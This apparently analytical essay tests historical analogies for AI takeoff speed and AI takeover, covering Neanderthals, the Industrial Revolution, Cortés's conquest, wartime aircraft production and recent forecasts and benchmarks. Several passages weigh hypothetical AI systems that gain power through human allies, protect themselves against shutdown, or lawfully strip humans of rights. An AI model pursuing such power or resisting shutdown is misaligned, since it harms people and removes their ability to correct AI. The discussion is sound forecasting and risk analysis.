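If slow human generations explain the delay, we could measure the Neanderthals' displacement in generations instead of years. Five thousand years, roughly the minimum overlap in Europe, is about 185 generations of 27 years. Suppose one cycle of AI improvement counts as a generation. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and 185 cycles of that length would take 46 years. Some fine-tuning can be done in two weeks, and at that pace 185 cycles would take 7 years.

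How far one population pulls ahead of another depends on both the number of cycles and the gain from each. In the growth equations, an advantage of 0.1% a year, or about 2.7% per generation, turned equal numbers into a ratio of 148 to 1 in 5,000 years. A larger advantage would produce the same ratio in fewer generations. The next table applies the same arithmetic to a population of AI workers, or an economy run by AI, that starts level with its human rival and grows to 148 times the rival's size. The longest cycle in the table is two years, a plausible time for building a large factory.

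| Relative gain per cycle | Cycles needed | Two-week cycles | Three-month cycles | Two-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 185 | 7 years | 46 years | 370 years |
| 10% | 52 | 2 years | 13 years | 105 years |
| 100% | 7 | 14 weeks | 22 months | 14 years |

The results range from 14 weeks to 370 years. Only the 2.7% figure comes from the Neanderthals, and nothing suggests that AI would gain the same amount per cycle. We need evidence about AI and engineering to choose a row and a column.

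Counting cycles is also valid only for things that grow once per cycle. A human generation produced new thinkers and new workers together, since they were the same people, and passed knowledge on to them. With AI, these processes can happen at very different speeds, because copying a model can take minutes while building a factory takes a year or more. A two-week cycle might therefore suit some software improvements but would be far too short for power stations.

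The Neanderthals' losses were physical: land, game and eventually their lives. For estimating how quickly AI could displace humans from the physical world, the two-year column is a better starting point than the two-week one, at least until robots can build factories faster. A contest for control of computer networks or financial markets could move much closer to the speed of software.

Industry took 40,000 years, or nearly 1,500 generations, to arise. The same rescaling shortens that to 370 years at three months per generation, or 57 years at two weeks. Few people who use the Neanderthal argument would accept that AI needs centuries to build up industry, and they would be right to reject this, because AI would not start with stone tools. But AI would not compete with humans by hunting the same animals either, so the 46-year and 7-year estimates are no more reliable.

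### Neanderthals in a modern society

A thought experiment reverses the comparison. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for the best case that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. One participant imagined that scientists revived the Neanderthals, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrated them into society. As their numbers grew, it became clear that they could defeat the rest of humanity if they joined forces.

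The participant still doubted that humans would die out in the near or medium term. The revived Neanderthals might have substantially different values, on average, but they probably wouldn't want to kill everyone. The participant therefore thought that anyone predicting extinction, whether by Neanderthals or by AI, should explain specifically how it would happen. Someone pointed out in reply that the original claim was about taking over the world, not extinction. This person thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely but extinction was unlikely even after one, and didn't think a Neanderthal takeover seemed very bad in any case.

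The thought experiment separates the ability to destroy a rival from the wish to do so, which the real extinction cannot do. It also adds laws, markets and shared institutions, through which a stronger group could get what it wanted peacefully. But it is reassuring partly because it uses Neanderthals. Readers expect close relatives of ours, raised in our society, to have roughly human feelings, and they have less reason to expect this of AI. Barnett himself finds it highly plausible that AIs' values will differ substantially from ours, though he doesn't think this would necessarily lead to catastrophe.

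The example also leaves out speed. Suppose scientists revived a thousand Neanderthals and their numbers doubled every 25 years. They would need 23 doublings, or almost 600 years, to match today's population of about eight billion. Robots that doubled every year would complete 23 doublings in 23 years. Governments would have centuries to adjust to the Neanderthals and could revise bad laws many times, but they might have a few decades at most to adjust to AI.

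### Whether violence would pay

The Neanderthals came up again in 2024 in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Barnett argued there that even an AI with alien values would usually do better to stay within the law than to seize power by force. He said that war is expensive and wasteful, that others would fight back, including other AIs, and that the AI could be shut down if it failed. An AI that wanted an enormous number of paperclips, for example, could sell its services and buy them. Barnett also doubted that all AIs would unite against all humans. He thought future wars were more likely to be between coalitions that each included both humans and AIs.

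Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations applied to *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous for both, the Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, and trade might have avoided the risks. *Homo sapiens* had no single leader, and its members probably often fought one another. Yet the Neanderthals died out, which Grunewald attributed largely to the actions of *Homo sapiens*. He thought AIs might likewise compete with people for land and energy, and that their population might likewise be larger and grow faster than ours. He described the analogy as neither perfect nor conclusive.

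Archaeologists have found little evidence of fighting between Neanderthals and modern humans, which on balance helps Grunewald's case. If competition for food and land was enough to eliminate the Neanderthals, the heavy losses that war would bring did not protect them. An AI-run economy that outbid people for land and energy could likewise do great harm without attacking anyone.

Barnett's argument, however, depends on institutions. An AI can earn money lawfully only if others recognise its contracts and property, and the same rules may protect the people it trades with. As far as anyone knows, *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals had no common courts or currency. A band could not sell its hunting ground before losing it, or demand compensation afterwards. The Neanderthals' fate is therefore weak evidence of how well such rules would work between AI and humans.

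In response to Grunewald, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. He rejected the stronger claim that, by default, the more intelligent population will develop goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share the same values. One extinction is enough to support the weaker claim, but the stronger one requires evidence of how often such encounters end this way, which the Neanderthal case alone cannot provide.

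Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, worried about peaceful takeovers as well. He thought that AI systems, after gaining power lawfully, might decide that humans used too many resources. They could reduce people's rights by legitimate means and later cull them, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett did not consider a peaceful, lawful takeover very bad in itself, partly because he thought AIs could have lives as rich as ours. So they disagreed partly about what would count as a bad result, and evidence about the Stone Age cannot settle that question.

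### Possibility, speed and outcome

The argument makes a sound but modest point about what is possible. Human history shows that an intelligent population can start without industry and later build it, so a lack of factories is not a permanent barrier. This would be true even if the Neanderthals had never existed. It doesn't follow that AI could start from nothing, because AI needs chips and power to run, but AI wouldn't need to start from nothing if it can use what humans have built.

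The argument provides almost no evidence about speed. Epoch AI suggests more directly estimating how long AI would need to develop a particular technology, or what resources this would require. The estimate for a robot factory would depend on gearboxes and construction times, while the estimate for a new drug would depend on how long patients must be observed. The question of speed is also separate from the question of who survives. Barnett, for example, thinks AI could plausibly transform the world within a few months or years, but he does not expect human extinction by default.

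The Neanderthal case is most informative about outcomes. The Neanderthals were an intelligent, long-established population with larger brains than modern humans, yet they disappeared after the two met. Modern humans' advantage may have been quite small, so people today might be at risk from AI systems that were only somewhat better at growing, coordinating and using resources, even if no single system were overwhelmingly superior.

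How the Neanderthals disappeared may be less relevant to AI. Pinheiro uses the model by Amadei and colleagues, in which interbreeding slowly absorbs the Neanderthals, to suggest that competition between humans and AI may look more like integration than war. Barnett also thinks that merging with AI may be our best hope for long-term survival. But absorption in the model takes at least 10,000 years and depends on interbreeding. People and software would have to merge in some other way, and the model cannot show how long that would take or how much of humanity would remain.

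## Other historical comparisons and what they add

The Neanderthals' disappearance is a poor guide to the speed of AI takeoff, but writers on AI have drawn on many other parts of history, and their choice of comparison often determines their answer. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives several examples. The economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted that the economy would double every week to every month. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law. Someone in an online discussion grouped AI with earlier beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true.

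Yudkowsky takes this kind of disagreement as a sign that people are comparing things that differ too much. Last year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to how long this year's will take because the task has hardly changed, whereas AI and farming have much less in common.

A comparison is most useful when the same mechanism drives both cases. Yudkowsky illustrates why with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi was able to stop the reaction in time because he understood the mechanism, and he could not have done so by extrapolating from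 an earlier trend.

The cases being compared also need similar starting points. A country can raise output quickly if it has idle factories, but not if all its factories are already in use. The sample should include failures too, because studying only successful conquerors makes conquest look easy.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and work somewhat differently. These changes took about five million years, and humans have since landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that evolution found these changes by a very inefficient search. For example, a gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Yet he sees no sign that each further improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last. On his argument, AI systems that could deliberately redesign themselves should improve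 much faster.

Yudkowsky also infers from the fourfold increase in brain size that large gains in intelligence do not require exponentially more hardware. If the same is true of AI, it could make large gains on existing chips. But humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on knowledge through speech and writing, so he accepts that human achievements overstate the difference between individual brains.

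Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument in a 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss at length. He pointed out that evolution selected for reproduction, not for the ability to build technology, so chimpanzees are nearly useless at engineering. A process that steadily improves one quality can still change others abruptly. AI companies, however, select for usefulness at every step, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. In his version of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

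Yudkowsky replied that brains that evolved for tasks such as chipping flint turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. He argued that a small change can therefore open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers might find a similar one. He thought Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence, but no model of how it would. This criticism is fair, but Yudkowsky's own argument isn't precise enough to predict a date or a growth rate either.

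Yudkowsky doubts that the economy will double in four years before superintelligence arrives, because approval and adoption would hold back the effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if other steps cause the delay. On this view, slow infrastructure and regulation would keep AI's progress from showing up in economic statistics until a system became capable enough to get around them, so the eventual change would look more abrupt.

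In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers would keep pursuing all simple but powerful changes to their systems. Christiano's reply is strongest if the answer to both questions is yes. Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and only 30% for the second.

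One reason for doubt is that culture may become useful quite suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts, including the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A species whose memory and social skills improved steadily could therefore reach a point where culture began to accumulate quickly, even if evolution had favoured culture all along. A commenter replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Each skill might cross its threshold abruptly while the total number of skills grew smoothly.

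Ngo's other reason is that researchers overlook things too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early versions. If developers overlook a simple improvement while their computing power keeps growing, it could have a larger effect when they eventually find it. Ngo shifted only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and noted that even the smooth takeoff Christiano describes is much faster than most people expect.

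Erdil gave Patel a different explanation for the gap between humans and other animals. Humans learn from one another through language, while other animals learn almost entirely from their own experience. Patel saw that this could undermine the comparison with AI, because if culture removed a handicap that AI systems never had, those systems have no similar leap ahead of them. But he did not accept that conclusion, arguing that AI systems able to copy and merge everything they know could improve on human cooperation as much as humans improved on that of other animals. Yudkowsky considered both possibilities in an earlier paper. He wrote that learning to pass on even 1% of what one knows might matter more than going from 1% to 99%, in which case most of the gain from culture has already happened.

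In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related argument. The argument is that evolution created human minds that gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them, so AI training should likewise create a fast learner inside the AI. If Erdil is right, this analogy is weak, since human abilities grew so fast largely because people could pass on what they learned.

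The sample is also biased, because nobody exists to study the planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes much longer. The few who succeed will have opened the hardest lock about as quickly as the others, so their times don't reveal which lock was hardest. He concludes that the last few million years are too short to contain one of evolution's hardest steps. This makes the step from chimpanzee to human less likely to have been a rare accident. But the evidence concerns how hard it is to find a better brain, and doesn't show how quickly an intelligent species could build a power station.

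### Engines, canals and banks

Besiroglu told Patel that the term "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase enormously, he said, but many other things changed too, including farming, transport, law, finance and the size of cities. He similarly expects AI to be one of many causes of faster growth.

British history largely supports him. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but economic historians estimate that steam supplied only about 35,000 horsepower in 1800, compared with about 120,000 from waterwheels. Steam caught up around 1830 and reached about 2 million horsepower by 1870. Other changes were under way long before then:

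- **Transport:** a canal from the Duke of Bridgewater's mines roughly halved the price of coal in Manchester in the 1760s. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850.
- **Farming:** by 1851 farms employed only about a fifth of British workers, and the rest could make other things.
- **Finance:** the number of banks outside London grew from about a dozen in 1750 to several hundred by 1810. They helped to move savings from farming districts to industrial ones.
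- **Cities:** the 1851 census was the first to find that more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns.

Steam could not have caused the early canals or banks, though it did make the railways possible. Steam power grew about 60-fold between 1800 and 1870, while Britain's total output grew only four- or fivefold. A forecast of economic growth based on horsepower alone would have been far too high, and a forecast based on the number of AI workers could be too.

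However, a steam engine could not survey a railway, draft a law or set up a bank. People had to do that, and they took decades to work out how. AI could help with the intellectual part of each of these changes, so they might take less time next time. The horsepower comparison is therefore better evidence that growth will need many complementary changes than that these changes will take a century.

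A present-day example that Patel borrowed from the economist Tyler Cowen may be stronger evidence for delay. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, even though engineers have long known how to supply it. More of the intelligence needed to design a water system would not help much. Besiroglu agreed, and said that growth also requires capital, skills and supply chains. AI might help build up all of these, but it would have to do more than produce good designs.

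### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Mexica, or Aztecs, ruled an empire of several million people. Their capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 people and fell in August 1521. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the case in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small AI-led force could seize power without overwhelming technology.

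The conquest was less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. *Some Interpretive Ideas* (Fitch 2004), a teaching resource for the American Historical Association, recounts how Cortés entered Tenochtitlan peacefully in November 1519 but lost two-thirds of his men when he fled the following June. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a rival state whose people wanted to defeat the Mexica. By the final siege, according to AI Impacts, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards made up about 1% of the army or less.

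Besides soldiers, the allies provided the food, porters, translators and guides that an army of that size needs and that the Spaniards could not have supplied themselves. Historians increasingly emphasise this dependence. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) argues that the usual question of how so few Spaniards defeated an empire is misleading. Stefan Rinke, whose book is among those reviewed, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, many of whom used the Spaniards for their own ends. The archaeologist David Carballo, interviewed for Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, warns that the men who wrote the Spanish accounts wanted to glorify themselves.

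Technology still mattered. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), puts it at the centre of the conquest, and she includes printing presses, ships and navigation instruments as well as steel, horses and guns. Ships let the Spaniards bring in reinforcements, while the Mexica had no way to attack Spain, so the war took place entirely in Mexico. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Making Historical Arguments* likewise finds that better weapons partly offset the Mexica's greater numbers but could not have overcome them alone.

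Townsend also separates technology from intelligence. Drawing on the biologist Jared Diamond, she argues that people in Eurasia had suitable crops earlier, settled sooner and so had more time to develop their tools. She finds little evidence that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods, and thinks they recognised the technological gap almost at once. If she is right, the conquest provides little evidence of what greater intelligence can achieve, and better evidence of what a newcomer can do against a divided opponent unfamiliar with its technology.

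Disease helped the Spaniards too. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final siege, and Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico* calls European viruses even more powerful weapons than steel and gunpowder. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought disease was the main explanation, pointing out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

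Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but changed his mind after reading more history. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall view had not changed. His best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 without help from an epidemic. But Albuquerque wanted to control trade from the coast, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

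Kokotajlo denied picking only convenient cases, because he had predicted a third such conqueror before he found Afonso. That is better than searching for examples afterwards, but it still leaves out the conquerors who failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, later took about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. Pedro de Alvarado lost many of his followers in the snow of the Andes and left without conquering Peru. Both men had the advantage of Spanish technology, but neither found a powerful ally to supply what he lacked.

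Cortés gained an empire's cities, farms and workers in 28 months without building them. An AI system could likewise gain control of infrastructure by working with some people against others, so it would not need robots first. But the conquest did not increase production, and the Spaniards took the rest of the century to conquer the territory that became New Spain.

### American aircraft in the Second World War

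In the 2025 interview, Patel asked for a historical case in which a country urgently had to make more of something while one input was scarce, such as bombers during a shortage of aluminium. Erdil replied that materials are often fairly easy to replace. An aircraft made of a worse metal would burn more fuel but could still fly. He thought labour and capital were harder to substitute for each other, just as an excellent general could not do much with an army of 100.

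The United States faced almost exactly this problem with aluminium. It raised its output of military aircraft about 44-fold in five years:

| Year | Military aircraft produced (rounded) | Multiple of previous year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,200 | – |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.7 |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 |

Aircraft output doubled every 11 months on average, though growth had slowed sharply by the end. Aircraft counts understate growth in the later years because factories were switching to heavier planes. Demand also weakened, and monthly production peaked in March 1944, when the armed forces had nearly all the aircraft they needed.

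Factories and machine tools were the main limits at first. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and completed its first bombers about a year and a half later. Although money was plentiful and the need was urgent, the plant took about three years, until 1944, to reach its target of one bomber an hour. This was partly because Ford struggled to find and house enough workers, and partly because the bomber's design kept changing.

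Aluminium was the next problem. American production more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943, helped by electricity from large Columbia River dams that the government had started building before the war for other reasons. Engineers also tried to use less aluminium, partly by building aircraft from wood. Britain's Mosquito, a fast bomber made mostly of wood, was a great success, and furniture makers could build parts of it. The C-76, an American wooden transport plane, was so poor that the Army cancelled it in 1943 after fatal crashes. Erdil was right that designers could sometimes replace a scarce metal, but a replacement that worked in one aircraft could fail in another.

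The country also had a lot of spare capacity. It was already the world's largest economy, and roughly 15% of its workers were unemployed in 1940. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and turned their factories, managers and suppliers over to war production. By 1944 the whole economy had grown by only about three-quarters, while aircraft production had grown 16-fold. Aircraft production could grow this fast because it took workers, metal and machines from other industries.

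This makes the aircraft build-out a good comparison for the early growth of robot production, which also starts from a small base. It is much weaker evidence about an industrial explosion, in which suppliers would have to keep doubling too. AI-run factories might avoid some of Willow Run's delays, because a robot could copy a skill from another robot instead of having to learn each new job as human workers did. The factories would still need buildings, tools and metal.

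| Case | What it shows is possible | Speed | Dependence on existing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and humans | Modest changes in brains can lead to an enormous change in power | About five million years for the brains to evolve | None at first, but industry required long accumulation of knowledge and tools |
| Industrial Revolution | Growth can accelerate when many parts of an economy change together | About a century in Britain | High, since engines needed mines, transport, finance and workers |
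| Conquest of Mexico | A small force can gain control of an empire through allies | 28 months to take the capital, but decades to take the wider territory | Very high, and mostly supplied by local people |
| American aircraft, 1939–1944 | One industry can grow about 44-fold | Output doubled every 11 months on average | Very high, with idle workers and convertible factories |

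## What physical limits imply for takeoff speed

Conquest, invention and industrial growth have happened at different speeds in the past, and the effects of advanced AI probably would too. A forecast of takeoff speed therefore needs separate timelines for AI capability, technical knowledge, industrial output, and political and military power. These could all start from the date when AI takes over nearly all the work of improving AI, if that happens.

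AI capability would rise first, because improving it requires neither robots nor new factories. If extra AI researchers can largely make up for a fixed stock of chips, capability could rise enormously within a year or two. If they can't, research might still run at, say, four times its present pace, so a decade's progress would take two and a half years.

Industrial growth would start later. In Binder's model, an automated economy takes about four years to double its energy production for the first time, counting from when robots can do most physical work. AI could therefore be far beyond human level before energy production doubled.

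### A century of discoveries in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote in 2025, argues that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work, that would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold because technical knowledge depends on experiments as well as thought, and experiments can be slow and equipment scarce.

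Even that requirement looks easy to meet on the paper's conservative assumptions. Once AI matches the research effort of all human scientists, its effort grows fivefold a year, or almost ten-millionfold in ten years. This is about a thousand times the requirement and doesn't depend on an accelerating software loop.

The allowance for experiments is the weak point, because it assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of them. If σ is below 1, extra thought stops helping beyond some point, and even a thousandfold surplus past that point adds nothing. MacAskill's paper replies that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not advance at all. If half of all fields advanced 20 times as fast and the other half kept their present pace, average progress would be more than ten times as fast.

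But a single project often needs both work that can be sped up and work that can't. If half the time needed to develop a new battery goes to design and half to tests that nobody can hurry, doing the design work 20 times as fast makes the whole project less than twice as fast. It is therefore more plausible that a decade could produce a century's worth of discoveries than all the machines and medicines that would otherwise take a century.

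Political decisions might not speed up at all. The paper describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. For leaders, this would be like facing the original events while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

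### Four forecasts

Davidson and MacAskill expect fast software progress, followed by slower industrial growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth without an intelligence explosion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through existing institutions. Byrnes expects a very fast takeoff on very little hardware.

| Forecasters | AI capability | Industrial output | What mainly sets the pace |
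|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and MacAskill | About even odds that progress accelerates once AI does the research | Gradual start, then doubling every few years or months | Chips and experiments, then factories |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | All remote work automated by about 2040 to 2045 | Growth of 30% a year or more | Computing power, data and supply chains |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little room above human level in many fields | Gradual change over decades | Institutions, and the limits of prediction |
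| Byrnes | Superintelligence within two years of a new kind of AI becoming relevant | AI could rebuild industry without people | Discovery of the right algorithm |

Davidson and MacAskill disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu less about industrial growth than about whether AI capability can grow first. Growth of 30% a year would double output every 2.6 years, which is within the range MacAskill's paper gives. But Erdil and Besiroglu think capability and the economy have to grow together.

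In April 2025, Besiroglu explained to Patel why he expected AI to be able to do every remote job only around 2040, and Erdil only around 2045. Over about a decade, the computing used for the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten factors of ten, and AI had gained roughly one major ability for every three of these, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning about mathematics. Only three or four more factors of ten seemed possible before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. If AI still lacked several abilities, such as working coherently over very long periods, growth in computing would slow before AI had acquired them all. The estimate depends on how one counts abilities, since someone who counted coding and mathematics separately would find faster progress.

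They also doubted that better reasoning alone would speed up technology very much. Thomas Edison tested many filaments before he had a practical light bulb, and then had to build power stations and lines because homes had no electricity. Solar panels improved as companies made more of them, and nobody in 2005 had a design for the panels of 2025. AI could run trials faster than Edison did, but somebody would still have to make the panels.

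Their rejection of an intelligence explosion depends partly on when they expect human-level AI to arrive. When Patel asked how likely an explosion driven by software alone would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu answered "quite high". Computing power would not have grown much by then, so most of the progress must have come from software. Early arrival of human-level AI would therefore move Besiroglu much closer to Davidson's view.

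Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, which firms and professions will take decades to absorb. They also see limits to what intelligence can do. In a passage that economics writer Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion, they argue that chance causes much of the error in human judgement, and that in many fields trained people already come close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, especially teams of them. This argument is stronger for politics than for industry, because engineering work such as designing a better gearbox doesn't depend on predicting elections.

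Erdil thought that people overestimate how long institutions would hold AI back, because their intuitions come from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where regulators blocked technologies of limited value. AI that could do most jobs would be worth far more, and Besiroglu added that many voters would gain from it through their homes and pension funds. Large gains give governments a reason to allow AI, but governments may still act slowly, particularly if the people who lose their jobs are well organised.

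Byrnes disagrees with all of them about what kind of AI matters. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will eventually discover a different algorithm, similar to the one the human brain uses. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch, and that training would take a couple of weeks on somewhat more hardware. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. He thinks this will probably happen in 5 to 25 years.

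Language models have improved through a long series of efficiency gains, which might suggest that a new kind of AI would also need years of refinement. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that those gains came from the models' reliance on data and computing, so they would not apply to brain-like AI.

If Byrnes is right, neither chip factories nor power stations would slow the rise in capability. The brain is good evidence that a learning system can run on little energy, but much weaker evidence that only a few person-years separate a first working version from superintelligence, because nobody has built that first version. Byrnes also argues that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for language models. But Noahpinion reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, which counts against such a ceiling, at least in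 mathematics.

### Power through what already exists

An AI system without its own factories could still become powerful if the people who run factories worked for it. Holden Karnofsky argues this in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, and his argument doesn't require AI to be smarter than humans. Training a model takes far more computing than running one, so Karnofsky estimates that the chips used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more chips and win human allies.

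He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach us only through the internet. Most readers would find such a population alarming if it were hostile, even without bodies on Earth. The number of copies is less certain than the general point, because it assumes human-level AI arrives around 2036 and each copy can do one person's work.

A natural reply is that this kind of power depends on people, who could switch off the servers, refuse to repair a power station or stop delivering parts. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would make things harder for hostile AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find some protection against it. MacAskill's paper describes a similar dependence in politics, where even dictators need supporters to run the state and those supporters can abandon them. It warns that a dictator with loyal machines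 in place of officials and soldiers would no longer need such supporters.

Physical limits determine how long people keep their leverage over AI. As long as AI needs human miners, electricians and chip engineers, it has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative. Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, and therefore also about how much time people would have to notice a problem and correct it.

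Byrnes thinks human-level AIs could survive without humans almost as soon as they exist, and that the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. Those chips would give the AIs plenty of thinking time, but the AIs would still need electricity and, eventually, replacement chips. The evidence on how long it takes to build factories and robots therefore counts against his view, unless AI quickly found a much faster way to manufacture.

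However, leverage is useful only if people use it. They would have to recognise the danger, agree on what to do, and accept the disruption, which would be severe if hospitals and banks relied on the same AI systems. Cortés's allies could have stopped supplying food and porters at any time, but enough of them saw an advantage in continuing. Leverage would also shrink before AI became fully self-sufficient, because each job that robots took over would leave fewer people able to withhold their labour.

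A country or company that used AI to gain power over others would depend on people in the same way. Its rivals would have a further reason to act early because, as MacAskill's paper notes, accelerating growth turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. While output doubles every year, the leader's economy is twice as large as the follower's. Once output doubles every three months, it is sixteen times as large.

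### Longer tasks, with answers a computer can check

By late 2026, forecasters could compare their predictions with several new measurements. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that AI completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, it was about an hour on a set of largely software-related tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

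That is much faster than the seven-month doubling time Patel quoted in the April 2025 interview. At that pace, task length would have grown from one hour to only about seven by November 2026, although the comparison is rough because METR has since added harder tasks. If the new pace continued, task length would increase tenfold each year and pass 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

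METR's time horizon trend holds up well when its assumptions change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would move the projected dates by only about four months. One possible remaining bias is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

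Some forecasters now expect AI to automate coding and AI research sooner than they did before. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised its estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

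METR's trend favours Davidson and MacAskill over Erdil and Besiroglu on dates, because AI research includes a lot of software work. It doesn't show that progress would accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, since companies kept adding chips. It also doesn't test Byrnes's forecast, which concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

Rapid progress may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can easily train models on such tasks. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people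 at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, which fit the view that AI still needs people for much of its work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap when comparing estimates based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

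A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved at the same pace on ordinary research work as on METR's tasks, its ordinary research work would lag by only 18 months, and Davidson and MacAskill's timetable would hardly change. But Naam found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If the gap keeps widening, Erdil and Besiroglu's later dates become more plausible. Four months of data are too few to settle this. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

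### More code, but not much more software

The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared developers who used AI tools with developers who didn't, to measure how much of the extra work became finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in the app stores, but downloads didn't rise to match.

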